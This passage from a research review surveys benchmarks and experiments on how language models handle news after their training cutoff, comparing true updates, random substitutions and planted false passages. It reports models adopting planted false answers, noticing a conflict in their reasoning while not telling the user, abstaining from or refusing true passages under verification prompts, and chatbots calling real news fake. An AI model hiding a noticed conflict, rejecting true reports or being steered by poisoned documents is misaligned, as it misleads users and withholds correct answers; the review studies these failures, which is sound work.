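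The few failures are more relevant to news. One model answered from memory that Beyoncé had headlined a Super Bowl halftime show, and it kept that answer when given a document that named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. Across the question sets, models were 1 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep a wrong answer if the document mentioned it. Kortukov and colleagues call this parametric bias. They also induced it by adding the wrong answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". In one question set, this raised the share of questions on which Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer from 1.4% to 12.5%.

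This problem matters for real updates because an article about a new office-holder usually names the previous one. Entity substitution removes every mention of the remembered answer, so it cannot reveal the problem.

### Questions about a changing world

Other researchers start with real changes. They base questions on dated lists of events, news reports or successive versions of encyclopedia pages, and add new questions as the world changes.

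*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 human-written questions split equally into four types: those whose answers almost never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within about a year, and those with a false premise. A typical fast-changing question is which game most recently won the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game award. The researchers committed to updating the answers regularly, so a reply that was correct last year can be wrong today.

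In April 2023, no model without search answered more than 32% of the questions correctly when any false or outdated detail counted as an error. GPT-4 scored at most 15% on the fast-changing questions. Adding search results to GPT-4's prompt increased its overall score by 49 percentage points. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2026 audit by Suzgun and colleagues, the best chatbots with search answered about 95% of questions about the same day's news correctly, although those questions were multiple-choice.

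Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) built a much larger set, *TiEBe*, from Wikipedia's yearly pages of notable events, covering 2015 to April 2025. They collected the sources those pages cite and had a language model write questions from them. The set has 23,446 question–answer pairs, including translations, about 22 countries and the world as a whole.

Almeida and colleagues had nine models answer questions from memory. Accuracy was fairly stable for events up to 2022, then fell sharply for events from 2023 to 2025, when most models also declined to answer more often. GPT-4.1 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o overall but only 2 points higher on events before 2023, so most of its advantage came from its later cutoff.

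Even for events before 2023, the models' average accuracy was also at least 20 points lower for nine countries than for the United States. A model's failure to remember a reported event in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is therefore weaker evidence that the event didn't happen than it would be for an American event of the same date.

TiEBe consists mostly of questions with one permanent answer, such as whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020. A model that has never learned about such an event usually has no old answer that contradicts a report of it. FreshQA includes many questions whose answers change, such as who runs a company, so a model can remember the old answer and reject the new one. Neither dataset comes with passages for the model to accept or reject, so researchers have to add search results or write passages themselves.

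### One change of chancellor built both ways

Germany's parliament elected Friedrich Merz as chancellor on May 6, 2025. This is the kind of handover that Hossain and colleagues require in their dataset. Only one person holds the office at a time, Merz's term began when Olaf Scholz's ended, and Scholz had served long enough to appear in a lot of text.

Suppose a model with a January 2025 cutoff reads this short passage, written for the comparison:

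"Friedrich Merz became chancellor of Germany on May 6, 2025, succeeding Olaf Scholz. His party, the CDU, had won February's election together with its Bavarian sister party. Parliament elected him in a second ballot."

Entity substitution replaces Merz with a random person from the dataset and leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. With Mary Quant as the substitute, the passage begins "Mary Quant became chancellor of Germany on May 6, 2025". Quant, a British fashion designer who died in 2023, is one of the names in Longpre and colleagues' examples.

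| | Genuine passage | Passage with a random name |
|---|---|---|
| Successor | The leader of the party that won the election | A British fashion designer |
| Date | Ten weeks after the election | Two years after the new chancellor's death |
| Other details | The party and the word "his" fit Merz | The party and the word "his" still fit Merz |
| Predecessor | Scholz, as the model remembers | Scholz, as the model remembers |
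| Other pages | News reports and official sites agree | News reports and official sites name Merz |

The model may have learned in training who Quant was and that she is dead, which would be grounds to reject the altered passage. It has no such grounds to reject the genuine one, and its training data may even mention that Germany was due to vote in February 2025 and that Merz was a leading candidate. A model that accepts Merz as chancellor and rejects Quant is therefore reasoning well, even though neither was chancellor in its training data.

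A model that rejects Quant might still accept a competent hoax. The method of Xie and colleagues could produce a passage that names another senior politician from the same party, with a successor, date and details that all fit. Only the last row of the table would then distinguish the hoax from the truth, and a model tested with one passage and no search tool could not use that row.

Most substitution tests are also limited to facts the model already knows. Longpre and colleagues altered passages about such facts, which here would mean altering a page about Scholz's election in 2021. A model with a January 2025 cutoff should trust its memory about 2021 but not about May 2025, so results from one period may not apply to the other.

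### When the same behaviour scores as robust or stubborn

The table below uses invented numbers for three models. Each model reads 100 genuine updates, 100 passages with random names and 100 plausible hoaxes, without access to search.

| Model's habit | Accepts genuine updates | Accepts random names | Accepts plausible hoaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts its memory | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Obeys any passage | 95 | 95 | 95 |
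| Checks whether the details fit | 90 | 10 | 85 |

If accepting a random name counts as an error, a model that answers from memory looks robust on a test with only random names but resistant to correction on a test with only genuine updates. A model that accepts any passage gets the opposite results.

The model that checks details would do well in both tests but still accept 85 of the 100 plausible hoaxes. A dataset of genuine updates and random names can therefore overstate how well a model tells true news from false. The false passages need to be as plausible as the true ones.

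The scoring rule can also reverse a result. The third model's 90 rejections of a random name could count against it under the memorization ratio, because Longpre and colleagues treated the passage's answer as the desired one.

They also trained a model on data that included altered passages, with the substitute marked as the correct answer. On test questions whose answers had also appeared in the training data, the memorization ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unaltered news passages rose from 21.4% to 25.8%, so the training helped the model use true documents. But a ratio of 1.9% means that when the model gave either the true or the planted answer, it gave the planted one about 98% of the time. This is dangerous in a chatbot that reads whatever its users paste in, though it is useful in a system that reads only trusted documents.

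### Datasets that record the cause of a conflict

More recent datasets are designed to record why two answers disagree. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 real reversals from dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platforms' policies. In one, the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision in 2024, so judges no longer have to defer to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Each reversal comes with an up-to-date document and an outdated one. Both reflect real advice or rules that were correct when they were current.

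Ahmed and colleagues tested whether an outdated document could mislead a model that could otherwise give the current answer. With a neutral label on the document and no instruction to trust it, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When instructed to follow the document, they abandoned 66% and 75%. With the same instruction, four open models followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time.

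GPT-5.5, a newer and stronger model, had the same weakness. Without documents, it answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly, depending on the field, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. A test with only up-to-date documents would not have revealed this.

The researchers also kept the old document the same in 50 cases and changed only the current date, so that the advice was valid on one date and outdated on the other. The models' answers changed little, but when the prompt stated exactly when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. A year printed on a document doesn't show when its contents expired, and the models rarely worked out the expiry date.

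The facts are real, but Ahmed and colleagues reduced each source to a year and a statement of the recommendation. This makes the two versions easy to compare but removes the surrounding details that separated Merz from Quant.

The CONFLICTS dataset, from *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), covers disagreements between search results. It has separate labels for outdated information and misinformation, and others for differences of opinion, complementary answers and cases with no conflict. Each label has its own preferred response. For example, the answer to how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage should follow the most recent source.

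*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reproduces a prompt for having a model assign such labels. The prompt defines a conflict as outdated information when articles from before a change give one answer and articles from after it give another, and as misinformation when a source is factually wrong. An annotator who knows the truth can apply both definitions. But old articles about Scholz and a new hoax about his successor fit the date pattern for outdated information, so a model reading them needs evidence about the source as well as the dates to choose the right label.

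FutureBench and ClashEval, an earlier test covered in the next section, both include true and false passages. In FutureBench, a language model writes both kinds in the same style, so the false ones are much more plausible than random substitutions would be.

### The missing category for denial

None of these datasets has a separate category for replies that explicitly deny a real event. The table lists the categories researchers use and shows where a reply such as "Merz is not the chancellor, and this article is fake" would probably fall.

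| Study | Categories of answer | Probable label for the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Original, substitute, other | Other |
| Xie and colleagues | Remembered, opposing, uncertain | Remembered |
| Kortukov and colleagues | Kept, corrected, changed to another wrong answer | Kept, or changed to another wrong answer |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Timely, superseded, unclear | Superseded or unclear |
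| Lai and Huang | Planted, correct, abstention, other error | Abstention or other error |

Each of these labels also covers milder replies. An answer of "Olaf Scholz" without comment may get the same label as an accusation of forgery, and a cautious "I cannot confirm this" may be grouped with a flat denial. Multiple-choice tests such as Xie and colleagues' don't let the model explain its answer.

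FreshQA's false-premise questions come closest to measuring denial, but denial is the correct response to them. One asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open. He did not play, and a model gets credit only if it corrects the premise. In 2023, GPT-4 corrected the premise in 67% of these questions, and in 84% of those about events before 2022. Vu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained its models to handle such questions. Training like that could also make a model quicker to reject true premises that it doesn't recognise. To test this, researchers would need to pair each false premise with an equally surprising true one from after the cutoff, which FreshQA does not do.

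A correct denial can become wrong after a new event. In 2023, the correct response to the FreshQA question "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" was that he had no spouse. Vu and colleagues note that the question will move to the fast-changing group if he marries again. A model that still answered that he was unmarried would then be denying a real event, but FreshQA would record only a wrong answer.

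## Experiments with true and false reports of the same event

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested each question with both true and false documents, because a model that ignores everything it reads can do well on a test that uses only false ones.

### How far a false value strays from the truth

ClashEval has 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. For each one, the researchers took a document that contained the answer and changed that answer by a controlled amount. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar, invented or comical ones. For example, Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

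The model adopted an altered answer less often when it was further from the model's own. For example, GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 milligrams. It accepted a document with the correct figure, 30, but also one with an incorrect figure, 45. When the document gave 3, 12 or 300, it kept its own answer.

Models were also less likely to prefer the document when they were more confident in the remembered answer. In the steepest trend that Wu and colleagues measured, a rise of 10 percentage points in that answer's probability reduced the model's likelihood of preferring the document by 4.5 points. A model that assigns a high probability to Anna Berg being finance minister may therefore be less likely to accept a true report about Jonas Vik than a correction to a date it is less confident about.

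Some models were better than others at judging when to trust a document. When only the document was right, GPT-4o and the 2024 version of Claude Opus each followed it about 90% of the time. When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o still followed the document 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus.

That advantage depended on the model already knowing the answer. The news questions came from Associated Press headlines of March 2024. GPT-4o answered 97% of them correctly when given a true article but only 9% from memory, so the 61% figure comes almost entirely from other subjects.

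*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) states that a false passage can't help a model find the right answer, so the model's accuracy with false passages can be no higher than its accuracy from memory. On a set of FreshQA questions, GPT-4o answered 63.3% correctly from memory, 93.7% with a true passage and 5.7% with a false one. It could have done much better with the false passages by relying on what it knew. For events after the cutoff, accuracy from memory is close to zero, so the best a model can usually do with a false passage is to withhold its answer or attribute the claim to the passage.

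Wu and colleagues also tested a correction. The model answered with and without the document, and they kept the answer in which it was more confident, relative to its usual confidence in each case. This cut GPT-4o's errors from following false documents by about two-thirds and raised its overall accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but its errors from ignoring true documents rose fourfold, from a low starting point. The method has a weakness for news, because a model can be highly confident in an answer that is now out of date.

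### How FutureBench works

FutureBench, the test by Lai and Huang, extends the comparison to events that models could not have learned about. Its 3,629 questions come from the English part of TiEBe, the collection based on Wikipedia's lists of notable events. Of these, 1,827 cover January 2020 to April 2024, before the cutoffs of the five models tested on them. The other 1,802 cover November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of the six models tested on them, which fall between June and October 2024.

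Each question went through the same steps:

1. The model answered from memory, with permission to abstain. This showed whether it already knew the answer.
2. Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length in a news style. The true passage supported the right answer, the false one supported a planted answer, and the insufficient one left the question open.
3. Software checked the passages for the wording of each answer. A false passage, for instance, had to contain the planted answer and not the right one.
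4. The model answered again with each passage, under different instructions.
5. Gemini 3 Flash labelled each reply as correct, planted, an abstention or another error.

One question is whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020. The correct answer is Xavier Becerra, but the nominee in the false passage is Julian Castro.

The baseline prompt warns that the passage may be incomplete or incorrect. It tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believes if the two conflict. A second prompt, called Verify, tells the model to check whether the passage is sufficient, consistent and trustworthy, to base its answer primarily on the passage, and to abstain if the passage fails the check.

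Under the baseline prompt, GPT-5.1 showed fairly good judgement about the older events. It answered 92.3% of the questions correctly when given a true passage and adopted 42.7% of the planted answers. It knew 78% of the answers without a passage, so it could often recognise a false passage.

### Results after the cutoff

That ability disappeared on the later events. The table gives the results for both prompts. The gap is true-passage accuracy minus false-answer adoption, in percentage points.

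| Model | Baseline: false answers adopted | Baseline: correct with true passage | Gap | Verify: false answers adopted | Verify: correct with true passage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 82.7% | −10.7 | 89.0% | 63.4% | −25.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 82.0% | −6.8 | 76.9% | 62.5% | −14.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 94.1% | 86.6% | −7.5 | 94.0% | 82.4% | −11.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 86.9% | −5.1 | 91.2% | 78.0% | −13.2 |
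| o4-mini | 80.5% | 86.2% | +5.7 | 94.2% | 83.7% | −10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 71.6% | 0.0 | 60.9% | 56.0% | −4.9 |

A perfect judge would have a gap of 100 points. GPT-5.1's baseline gap is 86.9 minus 92.0, or −5.1, compared with +49.6 on the older events. The gap is 86.2 minus 80.5, or +5.7, for o4-mini and exactly zero for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the three showed much ability to tell true reports from false ones.

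The gap is only a rough guide, because the two rates count different errors. Any reply other than the right answer counts against the model when the passage is true, but only the planted answer does when the passage is false. GPT-5.1's negative gap therefore doesn't show that the model preferred false reports. Some true passages may have stated their answers less clearly than the false ones did.

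A gap of zero is also ambiguous, since a model that repeats every passage and a model that always abstains would both score zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have been somewhat closer to always abstaining than the other models were. When the passage left the question open, it abstained 80.9% of the time, more than any other model, while GPT-4.1 Mini abstained 27.0% of the time.

Even o4-mini's small positive gap may come from memory. Without a passage, o4-mini answered 10.0% of the later questions correctly, the highest rate of the six models. Some of those questions ask about older facts. For example, one is based on an event in April 2026 but asks which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022.

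### The cost of asking for a check

With the Verify prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted false answers less often, with the rate falling from 71.6% to 60.9%, but its accuracy with true passages fell further, from 71.6% to 56.0%.

Claude mostly changed by abstaining more often. Of the 247 questions on which it stopped adopting the planted answer, it abstained on 243 and answered only four correctly. With true passages, it also abstained on 290 questions that it had previously answered correctly. The model had become more reluctant to use any passage, true or false.

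This result is predictable when a model is asked to check a passage but given nothing to check it against. The false passages were relevant, complete and consistent, and the model had almost no memory of events after its cutoff that could contradict them.

Whether the Verify prompt is worth using depends on how many reports are false. If 95 of every 100 reports that users bring are true, then at the rates above, the prompt would lose about 15 correct answers per 100 reports and prevent about 0.5 false answers. A false answer would have to be roughly 28 times as harmful as a missing one to justify using the prompt. If half the reports were false, it would have to be only about 1.5 times as harmful.

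Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, found a similar trade-off in AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as search. A system prompt that asked for humility often made the agents admit more uncertainty but also made them less accurate.

Abstaining isn't always a failure, because one unsourced passage is weak evidence. FutureBench's prompts also required models to give either an answer alone or a fixed phrase for abstaining, so they couldn't attribute the claim to the passage.

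### Instructions about which source to trust

The Verify prompt had the opposite effect on o4-mini, which adopted the false answer more often, with the rate rising from 80.5% to 94.2%. Lai and Huang suspected that the instruction to treat the passage as the primary source caused the increase. They tested more prompts on the 902 most recent questions, from December 2025 to April 2026. This table gives the results for o4-mini.

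| Prompt | What it tells the model | False answers adopted | Change in true-passage accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Use both sources and give the answer it believes | 82.3% | – |
| Passage-first | Prefer the passage, without a check | 97.3% | Not reported |
| Verify | Check the passage, then treat it as primary | 95.6% | −2.5 points |
| Soft | Weigh both, and prefer its own knowledge if the passage seems wrong | 69.0% | Not tested |
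| Adversarial-Aware | The passage may be deliberately misleading, so trust its own knowledge | 75.2% | −2.5 points |
| Knowledge-Anchor | Answer from memory first, then compare | 84.1% | +1.1 points, within chance |

The Passage-first prompt raised adoption above the baseline in all five models that Lai and Huang tested with it, and adoption in all five was lower under Verify. The priority that Verify gives to the passage therefore seems to raise adoption, while its check seems to lower it. The check had the larger effect in Llama 4 Maverick, where adoption ended below the baseline, but the priority given to the passage had the larger effect in o4-mini. The prompts also differ in their wording, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a single instruction.

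Soft had the lowest adoption, but without a test on true passages, nobody can tell whether it made o4-mini better at distinguishing true passages from false ones or more likely to reject both.

Giving priority to the passage did more harm on the older events, where the model often knew the answer. Under Verify, GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers rose from 42.7% to 74.8%, and its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%. In 552 cases it replaced a correct answer with the planted false one. The Adversarial-Aware prompt restored 546 of those correct answers. Across the five models, that prompt lowered adoption of false answers on older events and changed accuracy with true passages by less than one percentage point.

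Adversarial-Aware looks like an easy fix, but it would be risky for genuine updates because it tells the model that a passage contradicting its knowledge is "likely wrong". A model that remembers Berg as finance minister would then be instructed to reject a true article about Vik. FutureBench rarely tests this situation, because few TiEBe questions have an older answer that could conflict with the new one. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested a method that uses a model's memory to correct errors in a database, and found that it sometimes chose an outdated memory over a current entry. The paper advises against correcting the context from memory when the context is newer.

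### Limits of the test

The passages give a model little evidence of whether they are true. They name no source, and the prompts have no field for a publication date or today's date, so a model sees a date only if the passage or question includes one. One model wrote all the passages in a similar style and at a similar length, which removes clues such as amateurish writing. A careful reader could not do much better than the models with a single passage. The results therefore show how models treat unsourced text, not how they would treat reports from named outlets.

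Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and also labeled the replies to them. No person checked its work, but GPT-5.1, as a second judge, agreed with 92% of the labels in a balanced sample of 200.

The six models are also no longer the newest. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five later ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on questions in psychology, economics and health that the models could answer reliably from memory. When given a false document, the models gave its answer in most cases, and only about a third of the replies across all the tests pointed out the conflict. The study did not cover news, but it suggests that newer models still accept plausible false documents. If they often do so even when they can recall the correct answer, they are unlikely to reject a false report of an event they have no memory of.

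A model can notice a conflict without telling the user. Gemini and the two open-weight models that Luo and colleagues tested mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. In FutureBench, Lai and Huang returned to 31 later questions on which o4-mini had dropped a correct answer under the Verify prompt, and asked it to state what it knew before answering. It gave the planted answer 27 times, without mentioning its earlier answer or a conflict.

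FutureBench has no separate label for denial, so a fall in how often a model adopts false answers does not show how often it would call an article fake.

### Why models accept passages but deny news

Under the baseline prompt, these models correctly answered 72% to 87% of questions about post-cutoff events when given a true passage. Yet ChatGPT denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured, and Gemini 3 called Andrej Karpathy's articles fake. Several differences between the test and these incidents can explain the contrast.

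ChatGPT apparently didn't search in the Maduro case, so it had no report to accept. *BlindToChange* (2026) contrasts its own test with earlier work on knowledge conflicts, which supplies the update and measures whether the answer changes, whereas an agent in ordinary use must first detect that its memory may be out of date and then look for the change. A model could accept every article it reads and still deny an event that a user mentions without supplying an article.

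Models vary widely in how they respond when they aren't given an article. On questions about events after their measured cutoffs, Pęzik and colleagues found that the small model Gemma 3 4B declined to answer only 13% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always declined. A model that rarely declines to answer has more opportunities to contradict the user.

Unlike most FutureBench questions, public incidents also tend to involve facts that differ from what a model learned in training, such as who is president or what year it is. ClashEval's results suggest this matters, since models were less likely to accept a document's answer when they were confident in their own or when the document's value was far from it. Maduro's capture was surprising and also contradicted what the model had learned.

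Users' questions also differ from FutureBench's prompts, which pair a passage with a factual question that is easiest to answer by copying from the passage. A user who asks why something happened assumes that it did, and a model may have learned to look for false assumptions. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that methods for catching false assumptions usually made models reject more true ones too. They traced the problem to the fact-checking step, which often rejects assumptions it can't verify.

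Search reduced these errors but did not remove them. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash judged individual assumptions that the researchers had built from a public database. With web search, it rejected 93.7% of the false ones but accepted only 76.3% of the true ones. Wang and colleagues also estimated from 100 real user questions that about 13% contain a false assumption. If each question had one assumption to check, a chatbot with those error rates would catch about 12 false assumptions in 100 questions and wrongly dispute about 21 true ones.

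None of this fully explains Karpathy's session, because he did supply articles. FutureBench did not test Gemini 3, and its passages didn't come from a user arguing about the date. Even in FutureBench, GPT-5.1 failed to give the right answer for about 236 of the 1,802 true passages under the baseline prompt, and the published results don't show whether any of those replies disputed the event.

A model may also answer correctly while disbelieving the event, as Gemini 3 Pro did in its answer about the Department of War. FutureBench would have scored that answer as a success.

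## Fact-checking experiments on wariness and true news

Fact-checking experiments come closer to measuring denial than FutureBench does, because researchers directly ask a model whether a claim is true. The experiments are also relevant to a possible cause of denial, which is that developers' efforts to stop chatbots from spreading misinformation may lead models to reject true reports as well as false ones.

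Research on people gives some reason for this worry. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* cites an earlier evaluation in which fact-checks and media-literacy tips made readers more sceptical in general. It also cites a reanalysis of games that teach players to recognise manipulation. Players became more suspicious of the news but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

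### Three outcomes to count

A fact-checking test of wariness has to measure how often the model calls true claims false, how often it catches false claims, and how often it answers "uncertain" to each kind. The invented numbers below show a model's verdicts with and without a warning about misinformation in its prompt.

| Verdict | 100 true claims, before | 100 true claims, after | 100 false claims, before | 100 false claims, after |
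|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 70 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| False | 10 | 30 | 50 | 85 |
| Uncertain | 20 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

With the warning, the share of correct verdicts rises from 60% to 72.5%, but the model denies three times as many true claims. If 95% of the claims that users bring are true, the share of correct verdicts falls from 69% to about 61%.

Counting "uncertain" answers separately shows whether a warning made a model deny true claims or only withhold judgement on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly did the latter under FutureBench's "Verify" prompt.

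On *RealFactBench* (2025), a fact-checking benchmark, GPT-4o scored 70.07% on older claims and 48.74% on newer ones. It judged the newer claims less well, but the scores don't show whether it rejected more true claims, accepted more false ones, or declined to decide more often.

### A briefing on persuasion techniques

The playbook researchers tried to make a model better at judging new claims without making it more suspicious of true ones. They began with 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined and sorted the persuasion techniques in them into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Other groups included conspiracy theories, fabricated information and appeals to fear.

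The first part of the full briefing described the 13 groups, how common each was and which tended to appear together. In the second part, the model was reminded that a persuasion strategy "describes how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true", and that many true claims use the same techniques. It was instructed to save its scepticism for claims that were both implausible and full of these techniques.

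The main model was GPT-4o-mini, which has a cutoff of October 2023. The claims concerned eight topics from after that date, including a bridge collapse in Baltimore, the Paris Olympics and the resignation of Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. For each topic, the researchers used 30 false claims written by GPT-4o and five true ones they collected from news outlets and official sources. They gave GPT-4o-mini one claim at a time, with no documents. The model played the part of 50 Americans, modelled on real survey respondents, and rated from 1 to 7 how believable each of them would find the claim.

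With the full briefing, the model was warier of false claims and more willing to believe true ones than it was without a briefing. Its average rating fell from 3.25 to 2.63 for false claims and rose from 4.03 to 4.69 for true ones.

The researchers repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The next table gives each model's average ratings for the 40 true claims and for the false claims on which it had said it had no reliable factual basis.

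| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini: true | GPT-4o-mini: false | Gemini 2.5 Flash: true | Gemini 2.5 Flash: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 3.75 | 5.26 | 4.38 |
| "Is this claim accurate?" | 3.89 | 3.65 | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Persuasion techniques only | 4.20 | 2.90 | 4.82 | 4.38 |
| Reminder only | 4.19 | 3.78 | 5.45 | 4.17 |
| Both parts | 4.69 | 3.03 | 5.40 | 3.44 |

The third row shows the side effect that worried the researchers. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given information about persuasion techniques without the reminder, it rated true claims lower and false claims the same as before. Adding the reminder reversed the effect. GPT-4o-mini did not react this way, so the same warning can make one model's ratings worse without harming another's.

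For GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, the reminder raised the ratings of true claims but didn't help the model rank them above false ones. Over all 280 claims, the chance that the model would rate a random true claim above a random false one was about 68% without a briefing, 82% with the techniques alone and 81% with both the techniques and the reminder. Because the reminder raised the ratings of true claims, a chatbot that denies every claim rated below a fixed score would deny fewer true ones.

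An experiment with 749 American adults found no loss of trust in true claims either. The average rating of true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 under every briefing. The full briefing lowered belief in false claims by about 0.23 points, but its effect on people's overall ability to tell true claims from false ones was too small to be statistically significant.

### How much 40 true claims can show

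The full briefing widened GPT-4o-mini's gap between true and false claims by 1.29 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.23 to 1.34. This narrow interval reflects differences among the 50 simulated people, who all rated the same claims. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't cover the variation that would come from choosing other claims or events.

Forty claims are too few for a good estimate of how often a model denies true news. If a model called four of them false, its error rate would be 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 24%. The real uncertainty would be larger, because the claims cover only eight topics, and a model that doubts one claim about the Baltimore bridge will probably doubt others about it.

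The experiment also collected ratings rather than true-or-false verdicts. Gemini's average rating for true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, which is still above the midpoint of the scale. The averages don't show whether it would have called any true claim false.

Some of the true claims were not really news to the models. Three of the five claims about Project 2025, a conservative plan for the American government, concern its founding in 2022, its first director and a 1981 document it builds on. GPT-4o-mini could have learned these facts before its October 2023 cutoff. Other claims describe events planned long in advance, such as an Olympic opening ceremony on the Seine. The problem is greater for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because most of the events happened before its January 2025 cutoff. Its loss of belief in true claims is therefore evidence more about wariness in general than about post-cutoff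 news.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this caution in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, which studies fact-checking benchmarks that are supposed to be "contamination-free" because their claims are newer than the models. A claim published after the cutoff can often be settled from older facts. A model that accepts such a claim may only be relying on those facts, and it could still deny an event it has no way to recall or predict.

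The true and false claims also differ in style. GPT-4o wrote 192 of the 240 false claims using a prompt that listed persuasion strategies, while the true claims are mostly plain statements of dates, places and totals, such as the number of sessions at a conference. A briefing on persuasion techniques is well suited to telling them apart. It might work less well on true reports written in alarming language, and the news that chatbots have publicly denied, such as the capture of a president, is often alarming even when a journalist reports it calmly.

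### True claims with real evidence

In a much larger test, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence as well as claims. For *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, they collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 from Wikipedia's current events pages. They chose events newer than the models' training text and kept only claims that a model got wrong without evidence. They then showed the model a related passage and asked again. The prompt allowed two answers, "support" and "refute", so each "refute" wrongly denied a true claim.

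The researchers ran a second test on older claims from fact-checking websites and a dataset of numerical claims. The model had already given the right verdict on these claims from memory, and the passage it was shown was false. The table compares the two tests. Its last column is calculated from the published accuracy before and after the false passage.

| Model | New true claims still refuted after real evidence | Correct verdicts on older claims abandoned after false evidence |
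|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.7% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.5% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.8% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.0% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.7% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 45% |
| Phi-4 | 75.5% | 51% |

The two columns are only weakly related. If a general wariness explained both results, the models that refuted the most true news would also be the hardest to mislead. Llama 3 8B fits this pattern, since it accepted nearly everything. But Phi-4 refuted three-quarters of the true claims and still gave up half of its correct verdicts when a false passage contradicted them. DeepSeek-V3 was the hardest to mislead but refuted far fewer true claims than Phi-4 did. This is weak evidence, since it comes from seven models and two different sets of claims, but it suggests that rejecting true news is not simply a side effect of resisting false news.

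The first column overstates disbelief, because many passages do not establish the whole claim. One claim is that Chelsea beat Paris Saint-Germain 3–0 in the final of the 2025 Club World Cup and that Cole Palmer won the award for best player. Its passage names the two teams, the stadium and the date, but gives neither the score nor the winner. Another claim describes a hostage video and several air strikes, but its passage is about a ceasefire agreement. A careful reader would answer "not enough information" in both cases, but the prompt did not allow that answer. Some models may have chosen "refute" to mean "this passage doesn't prove it".

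The same flaw makes Llama 3 8B's 2.7% less impressive. The model agrees too easily, accepting nearly every claim, including those that its passage fails to establish. Its result in the last column is further evidence of this.

The percentages also apply only to claims that a model had already refuted from memory, so they measure how well evidence corrects a mistaken verdict, not what share of all true news these models would deny.

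Whether the passage corrected a wrong verdict depended partly on how consistently the model had given that verdict before. Sun and colleagues asked each question ten times without evidence. When DeepSeek-V3 had given the same wrong verdict every time, the passage corrected it in 47% of cases, compared with 68% when its verdicts had varied. Four other models showed a difference in the same direction, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B showed the opposite.

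They also propose a correction based on how steady the model's verdicts are. The model judges each claim several times with the evidence and several times without it, and the method measures how much its probabilities vary in each case. If the evidence makes the verdicts noticeably less steady, the method discards it and uses the model's memory. With this method, GPT-4o-mini judged 67% of claims correctly when the evidence was right and 55% when it was wrong. However, the method could lead a model to deny real news. A model might refute a new claim every time from memory, then support it in three runs out of five after reading a true report. The variation would count against the report, and the method could return to the original denial.

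In one example from the paper, a model reached a correct verdict without evidence about an event after its training cutoff. The claim was that the football club Everton played its last match at Goodison Park on May 18, 2025. GPT-4o-mini's response gave October 2023 as the end of its knowledge, but the model had information that the club planned to move to a new stadium and that the season usually ends in May. It concluded that the claim should be supported. Sun and colleagues call this a hallucination because the exact date could not have been available to the model.

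### A real accident called fake

Missing evidence caused a different kind of error in a test on short videos. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system with two fact-checkers, both based on GPT-4o. One examined the video for contradictions, signs of editing and implausible content. The other also searched the web. A small separate model, trained on labelled videos, combined their verdicts.

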